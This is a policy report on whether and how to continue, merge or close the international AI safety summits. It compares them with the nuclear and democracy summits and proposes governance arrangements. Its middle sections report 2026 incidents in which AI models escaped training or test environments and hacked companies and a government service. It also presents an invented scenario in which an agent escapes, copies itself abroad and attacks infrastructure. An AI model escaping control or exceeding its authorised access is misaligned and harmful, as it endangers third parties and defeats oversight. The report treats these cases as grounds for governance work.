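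Not all of this happened because the summits ended. Progress stalled after 2014, while leaders were still meeting, according to an index cited in NTI's *Washington Post Raises Concerns Nuclear Security Progress Post Summit*. Russia and the West fell out over Ukraine, and the pandemic interrupted inspections and travel. Holgate thinks some loss of attention was natural, because governments had permanently removed many of the risks. No one can know how much a fifth and sixth summit would have helped, particularly with Russia absent.

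Some progress did continue after the handover. An amendment strengthening the main treaty on protecting nuclear material took effect shortly after the final summit, and 20 more countries had joined it by the time Roth and Bunn wrote. In the Lowy Institute's *Ten years after nuclear security summits, what now?*, nuclear security expert Sitara Noor views the summits' legacy more favorably than Holgate does, crediting them with sustaining work at the IAEA after they ended. Noor agrees that leaders' interest has faded, but doubts that governments could revive the old format.

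Treaties, training and expert guidance therefore lasted much better after the summits ended than promises did. Losing the flow of new promises would be more serious for AI, because a company's safety framework covers the models the company knows about, and new ones come out every few months. By contrast, weapons-grade uranium that a country has given up stays gone even if political attention fades.

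### How the Summit for Democracy faded

The Summit for Democracy had no planned ending. President Joe Biden opened the first by video in December 2021. About 100 governments made more than 750 commitments, on subjects from media freedom to corruption, according to the White House's *Delivering on the Biden-Harris Administration's Commitment to Democratic Renewal* (2024). Five countries co-hosted the second summit in 2023, and South Korea hosted the third in Seoul in March 2024.

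The Summit for Democracy showed signs of trouble before its Seoul meeting. Swissinfo's *Is it all over for the World Summit for Democracy?* reported that nobody had settled who would host a fourth summit. The South Korean hosts had provided no translation and few rooms equipped for online participation. Sook Jong Lee, who helped coordinate civil society's part in the meeting, said the original energy "has evaporated" and many countries had become lukewarm.

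Several people suggested ways to continue the Summit for Democracy. Lee hoped Switzerland would take a larger role, and a Swiss ambassador replied that a summit could be an interesting platform if it produced concrete results. The Hill's *Poland should host the next Summit for Democracy, reinvigorate the global agenda* made the case for Warsaw. At Wilton Park, participants still wanted a regular meeting of leaders. But *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support* (Youngs and Carothers, 2026) reports that "No government stepped forward" to help continue the process. Two years later, Switzerland volunteered to host the AI summit.

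No closing text handed the 750 commitments to other bodies. The nearest thing to a handover came from the Democracy Cohorts, groups of governments and civil society organisations that worked on particular subjects between summits. According to the Summit for Democracy's *Democracy Cohort Outcomes and Recommendations for the Future*, their leaders presented results in Seoul and asked "all stakeholders" to support their recommendations. The request was so broad that any one government or organisation could easily ignore it.

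Some of the work has survived, mostly in organisations with their own staff and money. The Global Democracy Coalition, hosted by the intergovernmental body International IDEA, began in 2021 and now has more than 160 member organisations. In 2025 and 2026 it expanded an emergency fund for democracy groups that had lost American money. Wilton Park reported that some cohorts had continued between summits, and the leaders of one on financial transparency could check promises themselves. That cohort's co-leader published Brookings' *Advancing Summit for Democracy commitments*, which reviewed what governments had done about their anti-corruption pledges. It came out around the time of the last summit, so it can't show whether governments kept acting on their pledges afterwards.

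A proper handover might not have saved much more. In 2025 the Trump administration ended most American funding for democracy abroad, which would have damaged any successor. South Korea's government, which hosted the last democracy summit, was also poorly suited to preserve its legacy, because President Yoon Suk Yeol imposed martial law nine months later and lost office.

Attention declined after both series, but the nuclear summits left a list of tasks assigned to named bodies. Roth and Bunn could use it to report which governments and organisations had fallen short, which would be impossible with recommendations addressed to everyone. An equivalent list for the AI summits would record who should ask Mistral or Zhipu AI for the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

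### Telling closure, lapse and survival in name apart

When governments let a summit series lapse, they seldom announce it as they would a closure. A series can also survive in name only, when governments keep meeting but no longer do the work they started it for.

| What to check | Closure | Lapse | Survival in name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next meeting | Leaders announce that there will be none | No host, no date and no explanation | A host and a date |
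| Unfinished work | Named bodies accept particular tasks | Recommendations go to nobody in particular | Each host starts a new list |
| Earlier promises | A group has the job of checking them | Outsiders check a few | The programme leaves them out |
| Original subject | Another forum takes it up | It drops off leaders' agendas | Other subjects replace it |

Attendance is a poor guide to whether a summit series will last or still serves its purpose. Delegations from 52 countries came to the last nuclear security summit, in Washington, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*. The secretary of state led the American delegation to the last Summit for Democracy. More than 20 heads of state went to the AI summit in New Delhi, which shows that the AI summits are popular but not that they still deal with frontier risk.

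An international initiative can drift from its purpose quickly. In late 2024 Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Spain and Uruguay began leading an initiative called In Defence of Democracy, which started to develop projects on youth extremism, transparent algorithms and stronger civil society. Youngs and Carothers write that by April 2026 its meetings had become a fairly routine gathering of left-wing parties.

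A planned closure can also end up much like a lapse if the bodies that take over the work stop functioning. In 2016 the nuclear handover looked complete, but by 2025 the Global Initiative had stopped working and the Contact Group was barely active. An observer should therefore check the receiving bodies again a few years later, especially any that rely on cooperation between two rival powers.

By these signs the AI summits have not lapsed, because the next two have hosts. But they already show most of the signs of surviving in name only, since the last two hosts turned to other subjects and did not hold companies to their Seoul promises. The Geneva programme will be better evidence than the summit's motto. If the programme includes a session where the Seoul signatories have to account for their frameworks, the series still has some of its original purpose.

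The first sign of a lapse would be that no government has offered to host in 2029. Switzerland volunteered about 17 months before its summit. On the same schedule, a host for a mid-2029 summit would come forward by early 2028.

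## Keeping a separate venue for frontier-AI risk

A government that wanted to host an AI summit in 2029 would have to explain why it is needed when so many other forums discuss AI. Velasco gave one of the clearest answers shortly before the Paris summit, when she argued that governments need one meeting mainly about the most advanced systems. She was co-chairing GPAI around that time, so she had no obvious reason to favour a competing forum.

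### The argument for a narrow summit

Velasco developed the argument further with colleagues at Oxford. They argue that the most advanced AI creates cross-border dangers that simpler AI does not. A few countries and a handful of companies control it, so a small group could settle a great deal. Other forums treat AI as one broad subject. In their view, a separate meeting is therefore worth its cost, provided it sticks to advanced AI.

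The last condition matters most to Velasco. Heads of government and chief executives can't attend every event they are invited to, and she expects them to skip any meeting without a clear purpose of its own. A broad agenda also divides attendees' attention among too many subjects, and promises on unrelated subjects accumulate from one summit to the next until nobody can keep track of them. She wants the summits to involve companies and civil society and to follow the work of the safety institutes closely.

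Velasco and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an agreement that worked partly because its scope was clear. The comparison is fair, but that treaty covered a short list of chemicals, and nobody has an equivalent list for AI. Velasco's paper covers only general-purpose systems, whereas the Oxford memo also includes specialised ones that match the most powerful systems of the day. The wider definition could cover a model that only designs proteins, along with companies that have never attended an AI summit.

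### Two tracks and sixteen members

The Oxford memo, published in January 2025, proposes dividing each summit into two tracks.

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governing the most capable systems, including cross-border risks and compatible regulation | How advanced AI can serve the public, and its wider effects on society |
| Countries | A core group that meets set criteria | A broader group, which the host invites or the Track 1 committee proposes |
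| Companies | The leading developers, as participants or observers | A wider range of organisations |
| Agenda | A committee of Track 1 members, working from a plan for several years | The host |
| Results | Any political declaration | Other kinds of results |

Governments would agree on criteria for which countries qualify for Track 1 and review them periodically. The memo suggests four criteria: a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over companies that build the most advanced systems, its concentration of experts, and whether it has or is writing regulation. A table in the memo also mentions measuring computing operations, but puts a question mark after it.

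On this basis, Velasco and colleagues name sixteen possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Eleven of the sixteen signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, but China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the Emirates did not. The early summits already had two tiers. At Bletchley, all the guests met on the first day, and a smaller group of leaders met on the second and agreed a separate statement on safety testing. China belonged only to the larger group. The proposal's biggest change is therefore to bring China into the smaller group, which makes sense if the purpose is to deal with the countries that build frontier models.

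Track 1 members would also choose the host two years ahead, and only they could bid. The summit would rotate between regions where feasible, but no African or Latin American country is on the list of members, so those regions could never host. Switzerland is not on the list either, so under these rules it could not have offered to host the 2027 summit, although the memo recommends neutral venues.

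Another weakness is that hosts would keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables". Even if a committee put risk thresholds on the Track 1 agenda, a host with other interests could leave them out of the final text. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, and a small permanent staff would remind each host of what the last one had started. These arrangements would make it more embarrassing for a host to neglect that work, but would not prevent it.

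The memo is also slightly inconsistent about companies. It first proposes adding the leading developers to Track 1, with observer status as a fallback if only countries can be members, but later treats companies as observers. The difference matters if members vote on hosts. Two of the thirty authors worked for Google DeepMind, which would expect a seat, though the memo notes that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

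### What the 2026 update changed

In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues renewed the case for two tracks, a coordinated agenda, a more durable secretariat and technical meetings alongside the summits. The proposals are largely the same as in 2025, when the main recommendation was to keep the series focused on advanced AI. But after Paris and New Delhi, the group accepts that the summits will include a large public meeting and puts more emphasis on having enough structure to stop it from crowding out frontier work.

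This seems realistic, since countries like hosting big events and would resist giving them up. But it also means accepting that the series no longer does what the 2025 argument assumed. Track 1 would now have to be rebuilt inside a much larger event.

Five of the 2025 memo's authors worked for Chinese organisations, and none of them is among the update's fourteen authors. There could be many ordinary reasons for this, but the proposal depends on Chinese participation and would be more persuasive in Beijing with Chinese co-authors.

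### The dangers have become easier to see

The claim that frontier AI creates cross-border risks was mostly a forecast in January 2025. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes incidents from the summer of 2026. In July a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. Models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also went beyond the intended limits of safety tests.

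At least one case crossed a border. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service while being trained and evaluated. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients.

In these incidents, the models acted without anyone telling them to, and companies in both the United States and China had the problem, which is good evidence of a shared danger. This gives governments a better reason to meet than they had at Bletchley, even though none of the incidents seems to have caused a disaster and a sceptic could call them ordinary breaches for security teams to handle.

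Few countries control the technology, since nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. If anything, this supports a group smaller than sixteen. The other fourteen would have to justify their seats by what they add, such as Britain's testers, the EU's power over its market or the Dutch machines that make advanced chips, though the memo's four criteria do not mention chips.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

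The claim that no other forum concentrates on advanced AI is the most outdated part of the argument, because the United States and China now have one of their own.

US-China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Two years later, during President Trump's visit to China, the two countries' leaders agreed to start a new dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

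China and the United States added the details when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed this in public statements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

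Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two governments have therefore already discussed military AI, which the UN Global Dialogue is not allowed to cover.

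The incident channel is much less developed than the announcements suggest. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, what kind of incident would qualify or what either government should do after an alert. It cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Bessent expected the talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems, but the Chinese summary did not mention such checks. The next round was due in November, but by the 17th neither government had announced a date.

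The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi getting on well. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and relations could sour over chips before then. In the week of the meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips, and Bessent called for American companies to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

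Despite these faults, the dialogue includes the two most important governments and covers the right subject. A separate summit would add companies, other countries and some public record of promises. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted by EconoTimes, thinks the two governments could start by exchanging non-sensitive technical information. This is probably easier without fourteen other delegations listening. The summits' supporters would do better to treat the dialogue as a place for Washington and Beijing to prepare agreements, and to offer Track 1 as the place for others to join them.

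### Have the G7 and G20 filled the gap?

The leaders' lunch with AI executives at Évian shows that a dedicated summit is no longer the only way to bring the two groups together. Velasco thought a forum of states could not have produced the Seoul commitments, and so far Évian has not proved her wrong, because the executives promised nothing there.

The British plan for a Manchester Compact comes closer to what the Oxford group wants. Twelve of the compact's sixteen proposed members belong to the G20, and the EU represents Spain and the Netherlands in the G20. Only Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would have to come as guests. If the G20 leaders adopted the compact in November 2027 and assigned someone to follow it up, much of the case for Track 1 would disappear.

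But that plan still covers only one meeting, under one presidency. A separate summit series has the same problem with hosts, but a Track 1 committee would exist only to deal with frontier AI, so its members would find it awkward to spend a year on something else. G20 leaders always have other urgent matters to discuss, such as a currency crisis or a war.

### Was New Delhi a venue for frontier risk?

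The New Delhi summit hardly meets Velasco's own standard. It was a very large version of Track 2, with no Track 1 alongside it. Companies took part, but neither the declaration nor the companies' promises dealt with severe risks from frontier AI.

The 2025 memo predicted part of this, warning that adding subjects not specific to advanced AI would shift attention from a core group of developers to a much larger group of technology companies, and draw the summits into wider disputes such as those over social media. Velasco's prediction about senior people may also have come true, given the weaker American and Chinese delegations.

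A closed session on frontier systems, with a guest list and a named chair, would suggest that the Geneva summit is different.

### Objections to a small group

Track 1 would give 178 of the UN's 193 members no seat of their own, although the EU would represent 22 of those. Velasco and colleagues reply that these countries already take part in global bodies that discuss AI more broadly, and that Track 2 would be open to many of them. This is a weak answer for a country whose hospitals an escaped model might attack, because Track 2 would discuss AI's benefits rather than its dangers. The memo's other suggestion, regular contact with the UN, is more promising. Track 1 members could report to the UN Global Dialogue every year and let any country that suffers a serious incident join their discussion of it.

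Open membership would not solve everything either. Alanoca and Okolo point out that almost half of the speakers at the previous year's AI for Good summit, which a UN agency runs, came from technology companies. If companies can dominate a UN meeting, they could certainly dominate a small one where they have permanent seats, so Track 1 would need independent experts who can contradict them.

Choosing members by capability is also difficult. Velasco and colleagues admit that deciding who leads in AI is not straightforward. For example, the EU and its member countries hold six of the sixteen places on their list, while Switzerland, Israel and Brazil have none. Kenya, a founding member of the institute network, would also be excluded. A country that fell behind would be reluctant to leave, and one that caught up would need its rivals' approval to join.

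Governments could avoid most of the argument over membership by holding a frontier-AI session at the G20, whose membership is already settled, and inviting a few guests. They would then have to accept Russia and several countries with little interest in the subject. That might be a reasonable trade-off, especially since a group that includes South Africa, Brazil and Indonesia would look less like a club of rich countries plus China.

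American reluctance is a more serious threat to any version of Track 1. The German Marshall Fund reports that Trump rejected calls to slow frontier development and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on social media. Yet it also notes that his administration set up a nominally voluntary review of models before release, and the administration later agreed to talks with China. Washington evidently accepts that frontier AI needs special attention but dislikes letting many other governments have a say.

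The United States would therefore be more likely to accept a meeting of sixteen than a UN process, but it may think it loses nothing by dealing with each country separately. The other members would have to offer something it can't get from bilateral talks, perhaps early reports of incidents involving American models abroad, which it would otherwise hear about from fifteen separate sources or not at all. If the United States still refused, Track 1 would lose most of the important developers, and its remaining members could do little more than coordinate their own testing and regulation.

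The institute network and small scientific meetings can certainly do the technical work, and probably better than ministers could. Some people think they are enough, but the network's founding members did not include China, and Velasco and colleagues warn that relying on it too heavily would make countries outside it feel excluded. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, who follow the field closely, generally agreed on the need for independent evaluators beyond the institutes and for more data on how AI behaves in actual use.

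Scientists also have no power over the companies. They can report that a model escaped its test environment, but they can't ask its developer's government to stop the release. The failed meeting in Geneva in 2024 shows the opposite risk, that one side sends technical experts and the other sends diplomats. A useful frontier meeting needs both from every country, and someone has to arrange that with each government beforehand. Velasco imagined the summits as a hub for this kind of preparation, including a shared way for the institutes to respond quickly to new risks.

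### A hypothetical incident in September 2027

The following case is invented. On 6 September 2027, an AI agent from an American company escapes an internal test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. It copies itself to rented servers in several countries, including China. Over the next two days it disables a port in Chile and hospital booking systems in Kenya. The company does not know whether it has found every copy, and other developers do not know whether their own agents could do the same.

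Governments would need to warn each other, find the copies, help Chile and Kenya, and decide whether to ask all frontier developers to hold back similar agents for a while. Computer emergency teams, which most countries have, would probably do much of the cleanup. The decision about holding back agents is political, and it would require the American and Chinese governments and several companies from each country.

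The COVID-19 pandemic gives a rough idea of how fast leaders can meet. G7 leaders met by video in March 2020, five days after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, and G20 leaders did so fifteen days after the announcement. The times below are guesses based partly on those two meetings.

| Forum | Who would take part | How soon | What would be lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel | Officials of the two governments | Hours, if someone is on duty | Companies, Chile, Kenya |
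| Institute network | Testers from about ten countries and the EU | Days, if the company gives them access | China, Chile, any power over companies |
| G7 | Leaders of seven countries and the EU, with invited companies | About a week | China, Chile, Kenya |
| G20 | Leaders including the American and Chinese presidents, with invited companies and guests | Two to three weeks by video, or twelve weeks if they wait for Manchester | An established role for companies |
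| UN Global Dialogue | Any UN member, with companies attending | 2028, if the Dialogue continues | Speed |
| AI summits in their present form | Whoever the host invites | 2028, or perhaps five months for a special meeting | Staff and a procedure for an emergency |
| A two-track summit, if governments had set one up | Sixteen members and the leading developers | One to two weeks by video | Chile and Kenya, unless the rules let them in |

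The response on the first day would depend on the company, because a channel between governments is useless until a developer tells its own government that something is wrong. The developer may not notice right away. Anthropic found some of its models' intrusions in 2026 only when it looked back. Even if the warning reached Beijing quickly, Chinese officials would still have to believe that an American program attacking servers in their country was an accident. A prior agreement between the two sides on what such a warning should contain would help a great deal.

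By the end of the first week, the G7 could have spoken to the American developers, and the institutes might know how the agent escaped. Neither group could ask Chinese companies to check their own agents. Britain could bring everyone together through the G20 in the second or third week, with Chile as a guest and the African Union speaking for Kenya, but it would have to invite the companies one by one and work out what to ask them.

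A separate venue would therefore save perhaps only a week in 2027, because Britain happens to chair the G20 that year, has the best testers and wants an agreement on this subject. In 2026, a call for a joint meeting would have gone to an American G20 presidency with little wish to hold one.

Without a separate venue, the greater loss would be the chance to prepare. A Track 1 committee that met twice a year could agree in advance on what counts as a serious incident, whom a company must tell and when developers should hold back a similar system. The published proposals do not include an emergency procedure, so the members would have to add one. The G20 could agree on the same rules in Manchester, but in this example that meeting comes twelve weeks too late.

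If the agent had come from Moonshot, the American developers and the G7 would matter much less, and the G20 or the channel to Beijing would matter more. Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments, so a meeting called after the incident would have to start by asking the company how it tests its models and when it would stop.

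## Dividing the work and carrying out a handover

Governments can reduce the overlap between AI forums without closing any of them. They can hold meetings back to back, plan agendas together, have one forum report to another, or agree in writing on which forum handles which subject. Coordinating meeting dates is fairly easy, but dividing subjects is much harder because a forum has to give one up.

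### Arrangements short of a merger

UN members agreed in the resolution creating the Global Dialogue that it would "initially be held back-to-back" with AI for Good in 2026 and with a UN forum on science and technology in 2027, according to the text reproduced by the ITU. The organisers only have to agree on dates and a venue.

In 2027 AI for Good will share a week in Geneva with the AI summit, but the UN session in New York ends almost seven weeks earlier. Delegations will have to make a second journey, but the gap could give the summit's organisers time to use the UN session's results, which they would not have if the two meetings were held in the same week. The UN session's co-chairs took two months to publish their summary in 2026, and at that pace the next one would come out after the Geneva summit. To have the results in time, Swiss officials would have to ask for a short note by the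 end of May.

Planning agendas together takes more effort. Velasco and colleagues advise the summit organisers to stay in regular contact with the UN by aligning schedules, sharing information and keeping the summits' work on advanced AI distinct from the UN's broader digital work. Officials could start this without anyone's permission. In the same memo, they propose that ministers and technical experts meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises and prepare the next agenda. These meetings would need permanent staff, which the summits lack.

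Switzerland has made a modest start. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, announced the dates of the Geneva summit at the UN Dialogue in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also said that Switzerland wanted to connect rule-making, science and practical uses of AI more closely. The Global Network Initiative reports that the Dialogue's co-chairs discussed what should happen before the New York session and the Geneva summit at an event right after the Dialogue, where the Swiss foreign ministry also spoke. These contacts are helpful but have not produced a common agenda. The "Road to Geneva", a series of preparatory events that the Swiss Federal Office of Communications has opened to governments, companies and researchers, could help produce one. The UN panel or the OECD could hold one of these events.

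The UN already has an example of one body reporting to another. A working group of more than 60 UN bodies had to map the UN's programmes for building AI skills, look for gaps and report to the Dialogue. It counted 623 initiatives, of which only 87 involved more than one UN body, according to an automatic UN transcript. The figure suggests that the UN has much to do to coordinate its own bodies before it coordinates others. Such reports are still useful, because governments now know where to ask for joint work.

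The AI summits have nobody to write such a report, and nobody could order a host to send one. The network of testing institutes could provide one instead. Finlay wants to link the network to the UN's scientific panel, so that more countries help define what testers measure and how. The network's members would have to agree, including the United States, which dislikes global governance of AI. They might agree more easily if the network shared its methods but not its test results for particular models.

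A written division of subjects would do most to reduce duplication. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador working on the summit, came close to promising one in New Delhi. He said Switzerland would try not to "duplicate processes and instruments that already exist and work", and named AI for Good, the OECD and GPAI among the bodies to build on (Schneider, 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*). But he did not name any subject that the summit would leave to them.

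Schneider also doubts that one institution could govern AI, and compares AI to engines, which are governed by thousands of technical, legal and social norms in different settings. Rules for aircraft are more uniform around the world than rules for cars, because cars mostly stay in one place. It is sensible to divide the work on AI in the same way, since a frontier model that people use everywhere needs common rules and a city's system for planning bus routes does not. Someone would still have to enforce the division. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel tried to separate their subjects informally, and both were soon writing about loss of control.

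### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

The best-known proposal for coordination is a "Dialogue of the dialogues", but the phrase has several meanings. Co-chair Rein Tammsaar used it before the UN meeting, when he said there was "no place where all this would come together", according to ITU's *July in Geneva brings critical global AI conversations*. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the whole event in similar words, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. In the programme, the phrase referred to a 90-minute plenary on the second afternoon. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the panellists stressed human rights and the UN's role in bringing coherence to AI governance, but does not mention any division of work.

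Chatham House treats the "Dialogue of Dialogues" as a proposal that came out of the meeting. Small coalitions of governments, companies and researchers would work on particular problems, such as pooling computing power or detecting deepfakes, and the UN would connect them. Chatham House compares this to the UN's climate science panel, its aviation agency and the World Health Organization. The comparison is loose, because the climate panel reviews research while the aviation agency sets standards that airlines depend on. An organiser would need to know which of those jobs the Dialogue of Dialogues is meant to do.

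Chatham House is clearer about what the approach requires. It says the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies should lead it, regulators should work with companies on shared safety benchmarks, and the meetings should take place alongside AI for Good, with safeguards against too much corporate influence. The meetings can't take place alongside AI for Good in 2027, because the two events are in different cities and months. The approach would also be a poor substitute for a summit on frontier risk, because it could not bind the United States or China.

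Several organisations have endorsed the general idea of building on existing work. The OECD (2026), for example, told the UN that it supported this aim of the Dialogue. The UN also runs a Partnerships Hub, an online showcase of more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives, which could help people avoid duplicating existing projects. But organisations list their projects voluntarily, and they don't have to stop or hand over any work to do so.

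### New York University's options paper

A more formal proposal came from New York University's Center on International Cooperation six months before the first UN session. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) suggested that governments negotiate a roadmap with six annexes. One would be a common framework for testing frontier models. Another, the Institutional Coherence Options Paper, would deal with the overlap between forums.

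The UN Secretary-General would write the paper. It would map the existing bodies, show where poor coordination causes problems, and compare three models: a council for AI governance, a coordinating mechanism between agencies, and a global observatory. It would describe each model's functions and who reports to whom. Governments could later use the map to streamline the bodies. This is the only one of the coordination proposals that might lead to a merger, and it would require little more than a few officials' time.

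Camelli and de Mooij allow 24 months for the roadmap: six for consultation, twelve for thematic meetings and six for negotiating a text to send to the General Assembly. That is hard to reconcile with the design of the Dialogue, whose 2026 session could produce only a co-chairs' summary. The options paper could still go ahead without the rest if governments asked for it in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs' summary calls for "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives", according to the UN Innovation Network, but none of its four areas of agreement includes a request for an options paper.

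The proposal predicts resistance from people invested in the Hiroshima Process and the summits, who may see the UN as a competitor, and suggests reassuring them that the Secretary-General's paper is meant to complement those efforts. This probably won't be enough, because the Secretary-General would be judging whether other forums should work within a UN-run framework. Governments could make the paper more credible by having the OECD and the summit hosts comment on it before publication.

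### How to carry out a handover

If governments decide to move the summits' work, they should tell the bodies taking it on before announcing the move. A body that learns of its new task from a press release has little reason to carry it out. Governments may still be tempted to start with the announcement because it is the easiest step.

1. Find out who can decide. The Swiss government controls the agenda of its own summit, and the Emirates control the next one. Neither can give away a report that Britain pays for or a network that belongs to other governments. The receiving forum has its own decision-makers too, such as the OECD's members or the chair of the G20.

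2. List the products. For each one, the list should give the owner, the funder, the date of the last result and what is unfinished. It should include promises nobody has kept, such as the missing safety frameworks of eight Seoul signatories, because these are the easiest to forget.

3. Name a receiving body for each product and get its consent in writing. "The international community" is not a receiving body. The nuclear summits did name their successors, but the participants could not instruct them, so consent has to come from the body's full membership where its rules require that.

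4. Secure money and staff. The consent should state how many people will do the work, who will pay them and for how long. Two analysts to keep track of company promises might cost half a million francs a year. That is only a guess, but it is a twelfth of what the Swiss Federal Council expects to spend on the main event in Geneva.

5. Set a date for review. Someone outside the receiving body should check after a year whether the work is being done, and publish the answer.

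6. Announce the result at a summit. Leaders can then endorse an arrangement that already exists, and journalists can ask about the parts that are missing.

GPAI's members could approve the terms of their move to the OECD, but the summits' guests would have to rely on a joint statement.

Swiss planners have already heard some of this advice. In April 2026 the AI conference GenAI Zürich and the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace sent them *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), a report on 55 written submissions and a round table of 42 people that Schneider helped to moderate. The report recommends that a way to track results be set up before the summit, and some contributors wanted a permanent platform in Geneva. Many were frustrated with summits that produce principles and no follow-up. But most contributors came from Swiss companies and universities, and severe risks from frontier AI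 are not among the report's five priorities. A new Geneva platform would also add to the number of forums unless it took over tasks from an existing one.

### A worked example for 2027

The following plan is an illustration, not a forecast. Switzerland has not announced a merger or a closure, and the Emirates still expect to host in 2028.

In a partial merger, frontier risk and the general declaration move to other forums, while a smaller AI summit continues to cover subjects such as investment and the uses of AI. In a full closure, the summits end and all their products need to move to other forums.

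| Product | Partial merger | Full closure | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' talks on frontier risk | G20, starting in Manchester | G20, starting in Manchester | Britain, then all G20 members |
| Record of the Seoul commitments | OECD keeps it; summit hosts question the companies | OECD keeps it; the G20 chair questions the companies | OECD members and the chair or host |
| General declaration on access and benefits | UN Global Dialogue | UN Global Dialogue | The Dialogue's co-chairs and UN members |
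| *International AI Safety Report* | Britain and Mila continue; the authors present it at the summit and the UN | Britain and Mila continue; the authors present it at the G20 and the UN | Britain and Mila |
| Institute network | Continues and reports to the summit | Continues and reports to the G20 chair | The network's members |
| New Delhi company commitments | Emirati hosts ask for an update in 2028 | Companies report through the UN's Partnerships Hub | The companies and the hosts or the UN |
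| Contacts and files | Emirates | Switzerland keeps them in case governments want another summit | Switzerland and the Emirates |

Switzerland would have about six and a half months from early December 2026 to agree all this before its summit.

| Date | Partial merger | Additional step for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| End of January 2027 | Switzerland agrees with Britain and the Emirates on what to move | The Emirates agree to give up the 2028 summit |
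| End of February | Switzerland publishes the list of products, owners and costs | The list covers all products, including the files |
| End of March | Switzerland sends written requests to the OECD, the UN co-chairs and the G20 chair | It also writes to the network and the report's funders |
| 3–4 May | Swiss officials present the plan at the UN session in New York | They ask countries outside the G20 and OECD how they want to take part |
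| End of May | The receiving bodies confirm their consent, staff and money | Switzerland postpones the closure if an important product has no home |
| 21–22 June | Governments announce the handover in Geneva | They announce that the series is over |
| End of September | The OECD names the responsible staff and publishes its first record | Senior officials hold a first follow-up meeting |
| 27–28 November | G20 leaders take up frontier risk in Manchester | They agree to return to the subject under South Korea in 2028 |
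| June 2028 | An outside reviewer reports on the results | Governments decide whether they need another summit |

Full closure would probably fail at the first deadline, because the Emirates would have little reason to give up their turn a year before it came. It would be easier to announce in Geneva that the 2028 summit would be the last. The Emirates would keep their event and could present the final results there, and the receiving bodies would have another year to find money. Governments would also settle the question before anyone offered to host in 2029.

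The partial merger depends mostly on Britain. Switzerland does not belong to the G20, so British officials would have to raise the proposal in the negotiations, preferably well before the summer. They have reason to, because a handover from Geneva would give the Manchester Compact a ready-made list of tasks. If the G20 could not agree, the leaders' talks would have no new forum, and the Emirates would have to be ready to keep frontier risk on their 2028 agenda.

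The OECD is a good place to keep a record of safety frameworks, but it would be awkward for it to question Chinese companies. Its staff could list public documents from Zhipu AI or MiniMax without the companies' permission, but somebody with better access would have to ask for the missing ones. South Korea is the obvious choice because it hosted the summit where the companies made their promises, co-chairs the UN session in May, and is due to chair the G20 in 2028. The same government would then have the task for two years, even as the forums changed.

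Neither plan changes who writes the *International AI Safety Report* or who runs the institutes, because finding new owners for them by June would add risk for little gain. Britain could separately look for a permanent home for the report.

### How a failed handover would show within a year

The most common failure is to give a body a task without a budget. Its managers accept the task and add it to someone's existing duties. In this example, it would be a warning sign if the OECD could not name the people responsible by September 2027, or if its 2028 budget had no money for them at the end of that year. The UN is especially vulnerable because it runs the Dialogue with existing staff and donations. It lists three foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry as having helped delegates from developing countries attend the 2026 session, which is a small base of support for permanent work.

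A merger can also lose members. At least 40 of the 86 countries that backed the New Delhi Declaration are outside GPAI, so they would have no vote if its members took charge of the Seoul record. The reviewer should compare the guest list in Geneva with the governments and companies that take part in the new arrangements, and note the rank of the people they send. A country that sends a minister to Geneva but an embassy official to the next meeting has partly withdrawn. The loss would be more serious if Chinese companies stopped answering letters, or if excluded governments moved the discussion to a forum of their own.

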